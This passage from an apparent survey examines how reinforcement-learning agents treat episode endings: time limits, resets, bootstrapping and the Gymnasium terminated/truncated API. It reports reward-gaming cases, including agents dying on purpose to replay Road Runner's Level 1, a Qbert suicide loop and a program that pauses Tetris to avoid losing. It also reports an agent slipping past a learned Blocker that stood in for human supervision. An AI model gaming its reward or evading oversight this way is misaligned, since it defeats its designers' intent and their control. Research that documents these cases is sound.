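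To test whether the longer horizon helped, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at several different horizons. Its win rate against the starting version rose with the horizon up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank towards the top of that range. Rerun, a second full-scale agent, used a horizon of 360 seconds and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Evidently, training could use consequences several minutes away, but the agent did not need a 14-minute horizon.

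An agent in a smaller experiment received rewards only for winning or losing and had a horizon of one hour. It learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. With that horizon, a reward 45 minutes away still has almost half its weight, so discounting would hardly have separated one game from the next.

#### What the hidden state held, and when it was cleared

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small additional networks to predict events later in the same game from OpenAI Five's hidden state alone. These networks could often predict which enemy buildings a hero would help to attack 30 to 90 seconds later, even though each training update traced the effects of the hidden state through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. Bootstrapping presumably explains how the hidden state came to hold information about events so much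 further ahead.

In one game against the champions, Raiman and colleagues saw the prediction of an attack on a tower disappear when an enemy hero came to defend it. This looks a good deal like an abandoned plan, although a network does not necessarily act on a prediction that can be read out of it. All the events the researchers predicted were within the current game.

Neither Raiman and colleagues nor Berner and colleagues state whether the software cleared the hidden state between games. Going by common practice, it very likely did. In code from SB3 Contrib, a collection of add-ons to a popular reinforcement learning library, a signal at the start of each episode resets the LSTM. According to an answer in LukasNothhelfer's forum thread *How to reset rnn states at episode end in a torch model?*, the library RLlib keeps the state outside the model and returns it to its initial value when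 an episode begins. PyTorch's documentation warns that if the start signal is missing, the hidden state will "silently carry forward across episode boundaries". So clearing the memory was normal, but it depended on a flag that a programmer could lose without seeing an error. OpenAI Five ran on OpenAI's own training system, so the behavior of these libraries doesn't establish whether that system cleared the hidden state.

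#### What else crossed from game to game

The weights of OpenAI Five changed during games as well as between them. The machines that played the games sent their data for training every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, and fetched new weights about once a minute. The weights therefore changed dozens of times during an average game, while the hidden state carried over from one set to the next. Berner and colleagues had originally waited for each game to finish before sending its data, but by then the data was hours old and often useless for training.

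Two other things carried over from one game to later ones. The software rescaled every input using a running average of all the data it had received, so each game had a tiny effect on the network's inputs in later games. The choice of opponents also depended on past results. In 80% of games the agent played against its latest weights, and in the rest it played against older versions of itself. Each older version had a rating that fell a little when the current agent beat it, and the software then picked it less often. The agent's inputs did not include these ratings, and reward from later games did not count towards the game that had changed the ratings.

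### Simulated robots

Researchers trained many robot controllers in simulators such as MuJoCo, with simulated robots that included a two-legged walker and a flat running figure called the half-cheetah. For these tasks, OpenAI's PPO code used a small network with two layers of 64 units and no hidden state, and a discount factor of 0.99. Episodes ended at a fixed limit, commonly 1,000 steps, or earlier if the robot fell over in a task that counted falling as failure, which the half-cheetah task did not.

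Running has no natural end at 1,000 steps, so the limit is a truncation, but OpenAI's code counted all reward after it as zero, as if the task had ended. The ICLR Blog Track post calls this wrong but keeps it to reproduce OpenAI's results exactly. The simulated robot therefore learned from a return that stopped at a point it could not predict, because its inputs did not include the time.

Resetting a robot simulator restores the starting state as completely as resetting an Atari emulator. The robot returns to its starting pose, apart from any small random variation the designer has added, and nothing is worn or out of place. As in OpenAI Five, though, the agents kept a running average of past observations across resets and used it to scale their inputs. After millions of steps, a single episode could hardly change that average.

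### Physical robots and the people who reset them

A physical robot's surroundings do not return to their starting state on their own after each episode. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that the standard theory assumes unlimited resets, and that training typically uses thousands or millions of them. When a robot is learning to close a door, for example, the door has to be reopened after every success. Researchers did this by hand or built machinery to do it, but they could also avoid the problem by training in simulation, as OpenAI did for its robot hand that turned a Rubik's cube.

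Resets of this kind do not fully isolate one episode from the next. A person puts the peg back near its old position, but not exactly there. The table may have shifted, the gripper's rubber may have worn down and the motors may be warmer, all partly because of what the robot did in earlier attempts. Someone who has just watched the robot knock over a cup may well move the cup before the next attempt. Some of these changes will show up in the robot's camera or joint sensors, so the policy could respond to them.

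After a full reset in an Atari game, an agent's weights are the only way it can carry over any preparation for the next game. A robot can prepare for its next attempt in other ways, but the ordinary episodic return does not reward it for doing so. The return therefore explains more than the reset does about why robots did not learn to set up their next attempt.

#### Dropping the assumed reset

Sharma and colleagues proposed a formal version of the problem in which the agent receives one starting state and has to carry on from there. They allow for occasional help by giving each step a small probability ε of returning the world to a starting state:

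p̃(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) p(s′ | s, a) + ε ρ(s′)

Here p is the ordinary probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and ρ is the distribution of starting states. The agent is reset every 1/ε steps on average. Standard benchmarks reset it every 100 to 1,000 steps (ε between 0.01 and 0.001), so it runs for seconds or minutes between resets. Sharma and colleagues suggest that one reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, or every few hours to few days, would be practical with a real robot.

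A robot's success can be evaluated in two ways. In the deployment setting, the robot practises without resets, and researchers then test its policy from ordinary starting states. In the continuing setting, there is no separate test, and researchers measure the average reward per step over the robot's whole life, with no episode boundaries. For a cleaning robot, the first measure is how well it cleans a messy house when asked, and the second is how clean the house has been all along.

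Some mistakes are permanent. A robot arm can always open a door it has closed, but it cannot retrieve an object it has pushed out of reach. The framework lets the agent request help in such cases.

#### What happened when the resets became rare

Sharma and colleagues first tested a standard algorithm on two simulated animals, a running cheetah and a fish that has to swim to a target, while reducing resets from one every 1,000 steps to one every 200,000. Both learned much worse with rare resets. This is surprising for the cheetah, which runs on an endless plane and never needs to go back. The researchers attributed the result to bootstrapping, because the chain of value estimates becomes extremely long and unstable when episodes don't end.

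To test this, they put a zero into the learning update at every thousandth step without interrupting the simulation, so the cheetah kept running. This fixed the problem for the cheetah but not for the fish. Once the fish reaches its target, it has to move away before it can practise reaching it again, and changing the update does not move the fish.

This experiment separates two effects that a normal episode ending combines. Setting the value after the ending to zero kept learning stable, and the reset let the agent practice from useful starting positions. Designers therefore had a practical reason to cut off the return even where the environment had no natural ending, regardless of how far ahead they thought an agent should look.

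The main benchmark has six simulated tasks, with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. Several methods train the robot to undo its own work. In forward-backward learning, for instance, two policies alternate, one closing a door and the other opening it. Each attempt starts in the state the previous one left, so the episodes are causally connected by design.

| Final success from ordinary starting states | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
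|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward-backward learning, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard algorithm, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forward-backward learning worked on the mug and door tasks but failed completely on the peg task, as did nearly every other method without frequent resets. Sharma and colleagues mapped where the objects had been during training and found that, without resets, the peg tended to get stuck around the box it was supposed to go into. Frequent resets had kept the robot near the places relevant to the task.

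Learning without resets had a clear advantage when the starting position varied, because a robot that always starts from the same spot does not learn much about the rest of the table. For the mug task, the researchers also tested the finished policies from starting positions all over the table. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, the forward-backward one lost 14.3%, and a third method called VaPRL lost only 2%.

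The two measures differed widely on the door task. The standard algorithm with rare resets never closed the door in the final tests, yet it earned an average of 0.37 per step over its lifetime, where 1 would mean that the door was closed the whole time. Sharma and colleagues explain that such an agent has a strong incentive to reach the goal and stay there. It gains nothing from practising how to close the door if nobody is going to open it again.

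Reset-free learning also reached physical robots. In 2022 a four-legged robot using a method called Dreamer learned in about an hour to roll off its back, stand up and walk, with no resets, so a fall was just another position it had to get out of. SERL, a 2024 software package for robot learning, supports the same pairing of a policy that does a task with one that undoes it. These systems remove the outside reset, but that alone does not extend the return. If the forward policy's return stops when the backward policy takes over, the forward policy still gets no reward for leaving the door in a convenient position.

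### The settings side by side

The last column of this table leaves out the weights, which carried over in every case.

| System | What ended a training episode | What the policy received | Hidden state | Discount factor | What else carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN on Atari (2015) | Lost life, game over or time cap | Last four frames | None | 0.99 | Replay memory; the game itself after a lost life |
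| PPO on Atari | Lost life, game over or time cap | Last four frames | None | 0.99 | The game itself after a lost life |
| TD-Gammon | End of the game | Board position | None | 1 | Nothing |
| AlphaZero | End of the game or a move limit | Current and recent positions | None | 1 | Stored recent games |
| OpenAI Five | Loss of a main building | About 16,000 values, including a clock | LSTM, probably cleared between games | Up to 0.99984 | Input averages; ratings of past opponents |
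| PPO on simulated robots | Fall or step limit | Body position and movement | None | 0.99 | Input averages |
| Physical robots with resets | Success, failure or step limit | Camera images or sensor readings | Varied | Varied | Wear, and anything the reset missed |
| Reset-free robots | Switch to another policy, or a rare reset | Camera images or sensor readings | Varied | Varied | The surroundings as the robot left them |

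## What agents learned about the end of an episode

OpenAI Five had a clock among its inputs, but most classical agents did not. A simulated robot with one step left before its time limit received the same kind of readings as one with 500 steps left. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with and without a clock to see how much this mattered, and their answer depends on the purpose of the limit. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a contest to cover as much ground as possible in a minute. In other cases the task could go on indefinitely, and researchers stop it only so the agent can practise from more starting positions.

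### A cut-off that looks like chance

A running robot that earns a reward of 1 per step might pass through the same pose twice in an episode, once with 500 steps left and once with one step left. Without discounting, the pose is worth up to 500 the first time and 1 the second time. A network that receives only the pose must give both moments the same value and choose between actions in the same way. Researchers call this state aliasing, which means that situations that differ in a way that matters look identical to the agent.

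Pardo and colleagues describe a time-limited task as a stack of copies of the same world, one for each time step. Every action moves the agent into the next copy, and the last copy leads to a terminal state. An agent that observes the time step can tell which copy it is in. Without that information, all the copies look alike, and the same action in the same state sometimes ends the episode and sometimes doesn't, so the agent can only treat the fixed cut-off as random.

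The size of this apparent risk depends on the agent's behaviour. If an agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, one of those T steps ends the episode, so the state seems to carry a risk of 1/T. If the agent always leaves immediately, the same state seems to carry no risk. The environment's rules therefore appear to change when the policy changes.

Aliasing also disturbs the learning of values. With a clock, the value estimate has two inputs, the state s and the number of remaining steps k. The target for a step that earns r is then r if the episode ends and

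r + γV(s′, k − 1)

if it continues. Without a clock, the same state gets the target r on some occasions and r + γV(s′) on others. The estimate settles somewhere in between and is wrong in both cases.

### Two small worlds with a time limit

In Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem, the agent starts in state A. It can stay there for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every step there gives a reward of −1. With a limit of 10 steps, the best plan is to stay in A for nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a total reward of 1.

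An agent with a clock can learn this plan. Without a clock, the first step looks the same as the tenth, so an agent whose rule is to jump will jump immediately and then lose points during nine steps in B, for a total of −8. Jumping at random doesn't help, because jumping at eight of the ten possible steps loses points overall, so the best an agent without a clock can do is never jump.

Pardo and colleagues note that if the time limit never varies, an agent can tell how much time remains from the time elapsed, which it could measure itself from the start of the episode. A recurrent network could in principle count the elapsed steps in its hidden state, and clearing that state at each reset would set the count back to zero.

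The Two-Goal Gridworld shows how aliasing can lead an agent to pursue rewards it has no time to reach. The grid has a goal worth 50 in the top right corner and another worth 20 in the bottom left. Each episode starts on a random square and lasts at most three steps. A move costs 1 and staying put costs nothing. The agent that could observe the remaining time learned to go to the nearest goal if it had enough time and to stay put if it didn't. The agent that couldn't observe it always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.

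The arithmetic explains why. A square next to the larger goal is worth 49, since the move costs 1 and the goal pays 50. On any square farther away, the agent may have three steps left, or two, or one. In two of these three cases the episode continues after a move, and the target includes the value of the next square. In the remaining case the episode stops and the target is just −1. The estimate averages over all three:

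v = ⅔(−1 + γv′) + ⅓(−1)

where v′ is the value of the best neighbouring square. With γ = 0.99, a square two moves from the larger goal comes out at about 31, one three moves away at 20 and one four moves away at 12. From four moves away, the agent cannot reach the goal in a three-step episode, so every move towards it wastes a point. Yet the square has a healthy positive value, which has leaked back from squares the agent visited with time to spare.

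Bootstrapping causes the leak. REINFORCE avoids it by adding up the actual rewards of each episode, so it never credits a square with the reward for a goal that the agent failed to reach. It still cannot solve Last Moment without a clock, because no single fixed rule suits both the first step and the last.

A third test environment had a less clear-cut choice. The agent drives a car in a queue, nine slots from an exit that gives a reward of 1. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of causing a collision that ends the episode. When PPO received the remaining time as input, it learned to weigh the risk of a collision against the time and distance left. Without that input, it learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each slot, and the mixture differed between training runs.

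### Nineteen control tasks with and without a clock

Pardo and colleagues then tested PPO on 19 standard tasks with simulated robots, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. On each task, they trained it ten times with the usual inputs and ten times with the remaining time as an extra input. Agents that received the remaining time scored higher on several of the tasks, and their training was more stable.

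With γ = 0.99, agents with and without a clock often improved at the same pace at first. On simulated walking tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid, the agents without a clock then levelled off. An unskilled walker usually falls over long before the time limit. As it improves, it reaches the limit more often, and similar poses start to lead to very different returns.

With γ = 1, the agents without a clock often got drastically worse as training went on. Discounting had been hiding most of the conflict, as the returns of a robot that earns 1 per step and never falls make clear:

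| Steps left | Return with γ = 0.99 | Return with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 95 | 300 |
| 100 | 63 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a single value estimate of about 95 to 100 is nearly right for the first 700 steps, but with γ = 1 no single estimate is right for long. Pardo and colleagues compared the values that agents learned on a pole-balancing task. When the agent could observe the remaining time, its estimate fell along the correct curve as time ran out, but otherwise the estimate was flat.

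Agents without a clock did reasonably well on many tasks, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, as with the five-minute cap in Atari games. The agent may rarely be in the same state at two different times. Or the observations may contain an indirect measure of time, such as the distance a robot has run. An agent without an explicit clock may therefore still have had information about the approaching end.

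### The photo finish

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. Its episode ends early if it falls. Pardo and colleagues trained it with a limit of 300 steps. When its input included the time remaining, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit. The dive gains a little distance, and the simulation stops before the robot would fall.

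The Hopper agent that could not observe the remaining time did not learn to dive at the end of the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 1, it sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

The dive is good evidence that a classical agent can represent the end of its episode, at least in the sense that its behaviour depends on how close the end is. With the clock as an input, the Hopper could learn when its balance would stop affecting its return, and it stopped protecting its balance at exactly that point. The dive is not evidence that the Hopper anticipated another episode, since nothing in its inputs represented one and its return gave it no reason to prepare for one.

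### Counting a continuation that never happens

If the aim is a robot that can hop indefinitely, the dive is a fault. One remedy would be to train without time limits, but short runs from varied positions often teach more. Pardo and colleagues kept the limits and changed what the algorithm did when it reached one. Their method, partial-episode bootstrapping, sets the value after a fall to zero as usual. When time runs out, it adds the estimated value of the state in which the robot happens to be. Over a whole run, the value of a state becomes

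V(s) = (discounted rewards up to the limit) + γᵏV(s_T)

where k is the number of steps left and s_T is the last state before the reset.

V(s_T) estimates the rewards that would follow if the episode continued, but the simulator resets the robot to the start before they can occur. The algorithm learns this estimate from other times the robot was in a similar pose with time remaining. A pose at step 200 may look much like one at step 50, and the algorithm has seen what follows step 50. This works only if such experience exists, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting positions when episodes are short.

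In the Two-Goal Gridworld, the agent trained with this method learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on the board, although its training episodes stopped after three steps. Hopper and Walker2d agents also trained with this method, on 300-step episodes, clearly outscored standard PPO agents in much longer tests, even one trained on 1,000-step episodes. A Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

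Pardo and colleagues also built a task with no natural ending. Each time a ball pushes a cube to a target, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the target moves. Training runs lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent.

Training the million-step Hopper took account of reward well past the point where each run stopped, so in one sense the agent's goals extended beyond its episodes. But the extra value belonged to an imagined continuation of the same run, and it would have been the same if no other run had followed.

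Partial-episode bootstrapping assigns a low value to a robot that is about to fall at the time limit, because it estimates the return from continuing in that pose. If the algorithm instead added the value of the next episode's first state, falling at the limit would carry no penalty, because the reset would put the robot back on its foot. Pardo and colleagues make the same distinction between their method, in which the agent never experiences the reset as a transition, and White's formulation, in which the reset is a transition from one episode to the next.

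### Splitting "done" in two

Partial-episode bootstrapping must take into account why an episode ended. For years, Gym, the standard library that Gymnasium later replaced, made the reason easy to miss. Its environments returned the same "done" signal whether the robot had fallen or run out of time, and gave the reason separately in a dictionary of extra information that many programmers never read.

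The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Gymnasium, described the problem in an October 2023 post, *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. In July 2022, Gymnasium's maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled time limits correctly. That tutorial used Google's software, in which the environment returned a discount factor instead of "done", much as White had proposed.

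Version 0.26 of Gym replaced the signal with two. "Terminated" means that the agent has reached an ending that belongs to the task, and "truncated" means that something outside the task cut the run short. The target for the value estimate becomes

r + γ(1 − terminated)·V(s′)

so the zero applies to a fall but not to a time limit. The maintainers considered a version of "done" that would carry the extra information while still working in old programs. They rejected it for that very reason. Old programs would have kept running with the same error, and nobody would have had a reason to fix them.

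A time limit counts as a termination rather than a truncation if the task is to do as well as possible in a fixed time. The agent should then receive the time remaining, and Gymnasium includes a component that adds it. The diving Hopper's 300-step limit was a termination. Each training run of the Hopper that kept going for a million steps ended in a truncation, although it may also have stopped at 300 steps.

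### Bootstrapping from the wrong episode

The correct formula can still give a wrong result if V(s′) refers to the wrong state. To save time, researchers usually run many copies of an environment at once, and each copy resets automatically when its episode ends. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes two ways Gymnasium handles these resets, both of which can mix up consecutive episodes.

In "same-step" mode, the call that ends an episode also resets the environment. It returns the first observation of the next episode and stores the true last observation elsewhere. This is harmless after a fall, because the factor 1 − terminated is 0 and removes the returned observation's value from the estimate. After a time limit the factor is 1, and pseudo-rnd-thoughts warns that a program that treats the returned observation as the episode's last will use the wrong state for its estimate.

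Suppose a robot loses its balance just as time runs out. Continuing from that state is worth 5, while a fresh start is worth 100. If the last step earned a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. If the agent mistakenly uses the value of the fresh start, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100, or 100, and the agent learns to overvalue the action that made the robot stumble.

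"Next-step" mode delays the reset by one call. The program gets the true last observation and sends an action as usual, but the environment ignores the action and resets. The program's records then contain a false step from the end of one episode to the beginning of the next. Towers's sample code leaves that step out. If a programmer forgets to do this, the algorithm learns from the false step as if it were a normal one, and the value of the old episode's last state moves towards the value of the new episode's first state. This error can spread to the values of earlier states if the episode ended at a time limit, but not if it truly terminated.

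Versions of Gym before 0.22 made the correct calculation harder still because, according to PyTorch's documentation, they did not return the final observation. The reset had overwritten it, so PyTorch's code substitutes a placeholder.

These bugs are the closest ordinary training code came to crediting an agent with reward from its next episode, but they would not teach it to prepare for that episode. If every episode starts the same way, as in Huang's model, the mistaken bonus only rewards the agent for lasting until the time limit, because an agent that falls gets no bonus.

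### When every step costs something

The value of what follows a true ending is zero, so whether an agent should seek one depends on what it would earn by continuing. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, another 1,000 steps are worth about −100, so an agent with nothing else to gain should end the episode immediately. With a reward of +1 per step, they are worth about 100, and the agent should continue for as long as it can. Adding the same number to every reward can therefore turn an agent that avoids the ending into one that seeks it, although it would not change the best policy in a task that never ends.

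*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reaches the same result for an idealised agent that reasons over a class of possible environments. It defines death formally and finds that the agent seeks death when rewards are negative and avoids it when they are positive.

The effect also appears in Atari games. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that an agent can score highly in Breakout if it gets +1 for every step it stays alive and 0 when it dies. It can stay alive only by hitting the ball, which also earns points. If the rewards are negative, the agent tries to end the game as fast as possible. The researchers considered the end-of-episode signal a leak of information about the task, so they removed it from their experiments. Their curiosity-driven agents still tended to avoid dying.

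#### Imitators that would not finish, or finished too soon

The same problem turned up by accident in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a given reward. In a method called GAIL, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. The agent's reward increases with D. Programmers set the reward to either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. With either formula, the reward after the end of the episode was zero.

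Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, worked out what the positive formula does in a world with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. They put the reward for the expert's first move at about 0.3 and for the second at about 0.477. Going back from the second state to the first earns almost nothing, because the expert never does it. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert is worth

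0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77

Going back once before finishing is worth about 1.06, because the agent collects the 0.3 twice. If the discriminator's outputs stayed fixed, going back and forth forever would be worth about 15. The agent gets the highest return by almost copying the expert but never finishing.

They also tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block against another. With the positive formula and the usual zero at the end, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. The same bias helped on the Hopper. They replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave 0.5 for every action, so every step earned the same small reward. The Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because it mostly needed to learn to stay upright, and a constant reward for not ending the episode was enough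 to teach it that.

Negative rewards had the opposite effect. In a related method called AIRL, rewards can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's behavior from the expert's, so the agent receives negative rewards for nearly everything it does. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents commonly finished the episode early instead of learning to imitate the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this "termination bias". In its experiments, GAIL with the negative reward formula failed to learn tasks with several ways to end an episode.

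To correct both biases, Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator also score the absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends. The agent's return then includes a learned reward for every further step spent in that state. If the expert's demonstrations end at the goal, finishing can therefore be worth more than going round in circles. As with partial-episode bootstrapping, the return includes value from after the end of the episode, but none from the next episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* objects that learning can still be hindered when an agent can finish in several ways and only some of them complete the task.

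Such biases can easily look like skill. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, therefore includes a pair of three-state worlds in which the agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early by entering a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in the first world and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased toward ending early does badly in the first and well in the second, so its score in either world alone would be misleading.

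An agent can learn these habits without any internal representation of an ending, because it only needs to assign higher or lower values to the actions that lead there. The agents that rush to the end are clearly not taking the next episode into account. The software starts a new episode at once, with the same penalty for each step, so dying early improves the return only because the return stops at the end of the episode.

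### Dying to stay on Level 1

In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird collects seed along a road while a coyote chases it. Agents from several research groups learned to get themselves killed on Level 1. If the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of that level, where the agent scores more than it can on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls this the Score Exploit and credits its discovery to earlier work by Marc Bellemare and others.

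Saunders and colleagues tested whether human supervision could stop an agent from ever making certain mistakes, including dying on Level 1. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked every move that was about to get it killed. They then trained a separate network, the Blocker, to take over from the person. An early version stopped the usual exploit, but after 16 million frames the deaths rose again, almost to the level of an agent with no supervision. The agent had begun to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That corner looked different from the Blocker's training examples, so the Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger.

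The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data. After retraining, deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an unsupervised agent.

This agent accepted a loss for a larger gain that came after what a human player would call a death, which makes it the closest of these cases to an agent that plans past its own end. But losing a life did not end the episode, so the points from the second trip through Level 1, which the death made possible, counted towards the same return. If training had treated each lost life as the end of an episode, as the 2015 version of DQN did, those later points would have been worth nothing to the agent when it died, and the trick could not have increased its return.

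In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter deliberately let each episode run through several lives so that their agents could learn strategies that spanned more than one life. They trained the agents with an evolution strategy, which involves no value estimates or discounting. In each round, the program makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, lets each play a game, and combines the 50 best into the network for the next round.

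One agent found a loop in Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life but earns enough points from killing the enemy to gain a new one, then repeats the process. The network received only the last four frames, so it probably learned a reliable response to an adjacent enemy rather than a plan covering several lives. Training selected for the score of the whole game, which favored this response even though each jump lost a life.

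### The program that paused Tetris

The best-known story of a program avoiding the end of a game comes from Tom Murphy (not the author of the reinforcement learning survey cited earlier). *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games. Murphy published the paper at a humorous conference, with a note assuring readers that the work was real.

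The program starts from a short recording of Murphy playing and looks for locations in the console's memory whose values tend to rise, on the assumption that rising values mean progress. It then uses an emulator to try many sequences of button presses and picks the ones that make those values rise. It is not a reinforcement learner, and it has no policy network or training episodes.

The program played Tetris badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, so it piled the pieces up as fast as it could and never completed a line. When the next piece was about to end the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

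Of all these programs, Murphy's had the most explicit representation of an ending. The Hopper's clock only indicated how much time was left, whereas Murphy's program could run the emulator forward and reach the game over. It did not have to fear the end to prefer pausing, because losing presumably made the numbers it tracked look worse and pausing did not. In Bubble Bobble, another game the program paused, Murphy suggests that pausing even registered as slight progress, because some numbers, such as the position in the music, kept advancing.

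In Bubble Bobble, the program did little to protect its early lives, since dying was a quick way to return to the corner of the screen where the character reappears. It played more carefully on its last life. When monsters closed in, it paused for about a thousand frames until the search found a promising sequence of moves, then unpaused and killed three of them. In Tetris, the search found no such sequence. A new game would have given the program an empty board and plenty of easy points, but it could only reach one by losing the current game.

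## Experiments that counted reward earned after a reset

After an agent loses a game, the game restarts and the agent can earn more reward, but a return that stops at game over does not include that reward. From 2018 onwards, several groups used standard algorithms to train agents on returns that continued through the reset. Most of the policies still received only a few frames of the screen or the current readings from a robot's body, so they had no information about earlier episodes.

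### Curiosity with no end-of-episode signal

When Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal from their curiosity experiments, they also took away the game score. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and two mazes. The only reward was the error of a second network, which predicted what the agent would see next:

reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

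Here xₜ is the current screen, aₜ is the action, and φ is a network that condenses a screen into a list of numbers. The prediction network f estimates that list for the next screen, and the reward is the squared distance between the estimate and the real list. Because f keeps learning from what the agent encounters, its error shrinks in familiar situations and stays large in new ones.

This reward is never negative, so if the return had stopped at game over, the agent would have had a reason to stay alive however little reward the game still offered. Without the end-of-game signal, the value estimate included reward from the next game, so dying lowered the expected return only if the start of the next game offered less reward than continuing the current one.

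In Breakout, the pattern of bricks usually gets more complicated and harder to predict as bricks disappear. After the last life, the full wall comes back, which the prediction network has already seen many times. The agents learned to keep the ball in play, and their scores rose even though the score was not used in training.

To illustrate the effect of removing the signal, suppose the prediction error averages 0.3 per step while the wall is half broken. In a new game it averages 0.1 for the first 100 steps and then returns to 0.3. With γ = 0.99, playing on is worth 30 and dying is worth about 17, whereas dying would be worth 0 if the return stopped there. The agent now loses much less by dying, but it still does better by surviving. If the old game had settled into a routine with an error of 0.1 per step, playing on would be worth only 10, and the agent should lose on purpose.

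The policy received only the last four frames, so it had no memory of having seen the full wall before. The wall was familiar because of the prediction network's weights, which affected the policy only through the reward.

A rising Breakout score is weak evidence that the agents had learned to avoid the reset, because hitting the ball is also the only way to break bricks. Pong provides stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a post about this work and its sequel, reports that the curious agent prolonged games against the built-in opponent instead of winning them. When one agent controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually got so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through random colours. The agents outscored a random player in roughly 70% of the Atari games, but in a few, such as Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random play.

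### Novelty across game over, score within it

Two months later, Burda and colleagues made a direct comparison in their paper on random network distillation. They ran most of their experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, and earlier agents had rarely earned much.

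"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also replaced the earlier curiosity reward, which was larger when the agent predicted the next screen badly. An agent with that reward can get stuck watching something random that never becomes predictable. In Montezuma's Revenge, one such agent went back and forth between two rooms because sticky actions made it impossible to predict at the doorway which room the next screen would show. The new bonus uses a network with fixed random weights, which turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network that learns to reproduce the list. The bonus is the second network's error, which falls as a screen becomes familiar because the list for that screen never changes.

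Agents trained on this bonus alone explored more rooms and reached higher scores when the bonus kept counting after game over than when it stopped there. This is better evidence than the Breakout scores because both groups of agents had the same bonus and differed in whether game over cut it off. When the bonus kept counting, agents explored more rooms with γ = 0.999 than with γ = 0.99, and one run found 21 of the 24.

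When Burda and colleagues added the game score to the novelty bonus, they counted rewards earned after game over only for the bonus, so that the agent could not gain by dying to restart. Restarting soon earns little bonus, because the bonus for a room shrinks each time the agent visits it, whereas the points for a key stay the same. The network had a separate value output for each return, and the program added the two resulting advantages, giving the score twice the weight of the bonus.

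When both rewards used γ = 0.99, agents still found more rooms if the bonus was counted past game over, but their average score hardly changed. Raising γ to 0.999 for the score, which extends the horizon from about 7 seconds to a little over a minute, improved results greatly. Raising γ for the bonus too made results worse, although the longer horizon had helped when the bonus was the only reward. The size of these differences is uncertain, since one setting gave quite different averages in two sets of runs. This may be because so much depends on whether an agent leaves the first room to the left or the right.

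In a longer experiment, one run out of ten found all 24 rooms, finished the level once and scored 17,500 points. Most agents were held back by poor planning within a single game. The level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The agent has to save keys for the end by leaving easier doors shut, which means giving up an immediate reward. Even with reward counted beyond game over, the bonus was too weak to teach the agent this long plan, and it only rarely found it by chance.

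#### A value estimate that repeated itself

A programming error once caused game score to be counted across game overs. The error set an array to zero, so the program treated the score as one endless stream. According to OpenAI, the researchers discovered this only because the estimate of future score looked "suspiciously periodic". The estimate presumably rose whenever a game was about to end, because the easy points of a new one were near. If so, the network had learned to value points from the next game.

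### Robots that fall and carry on

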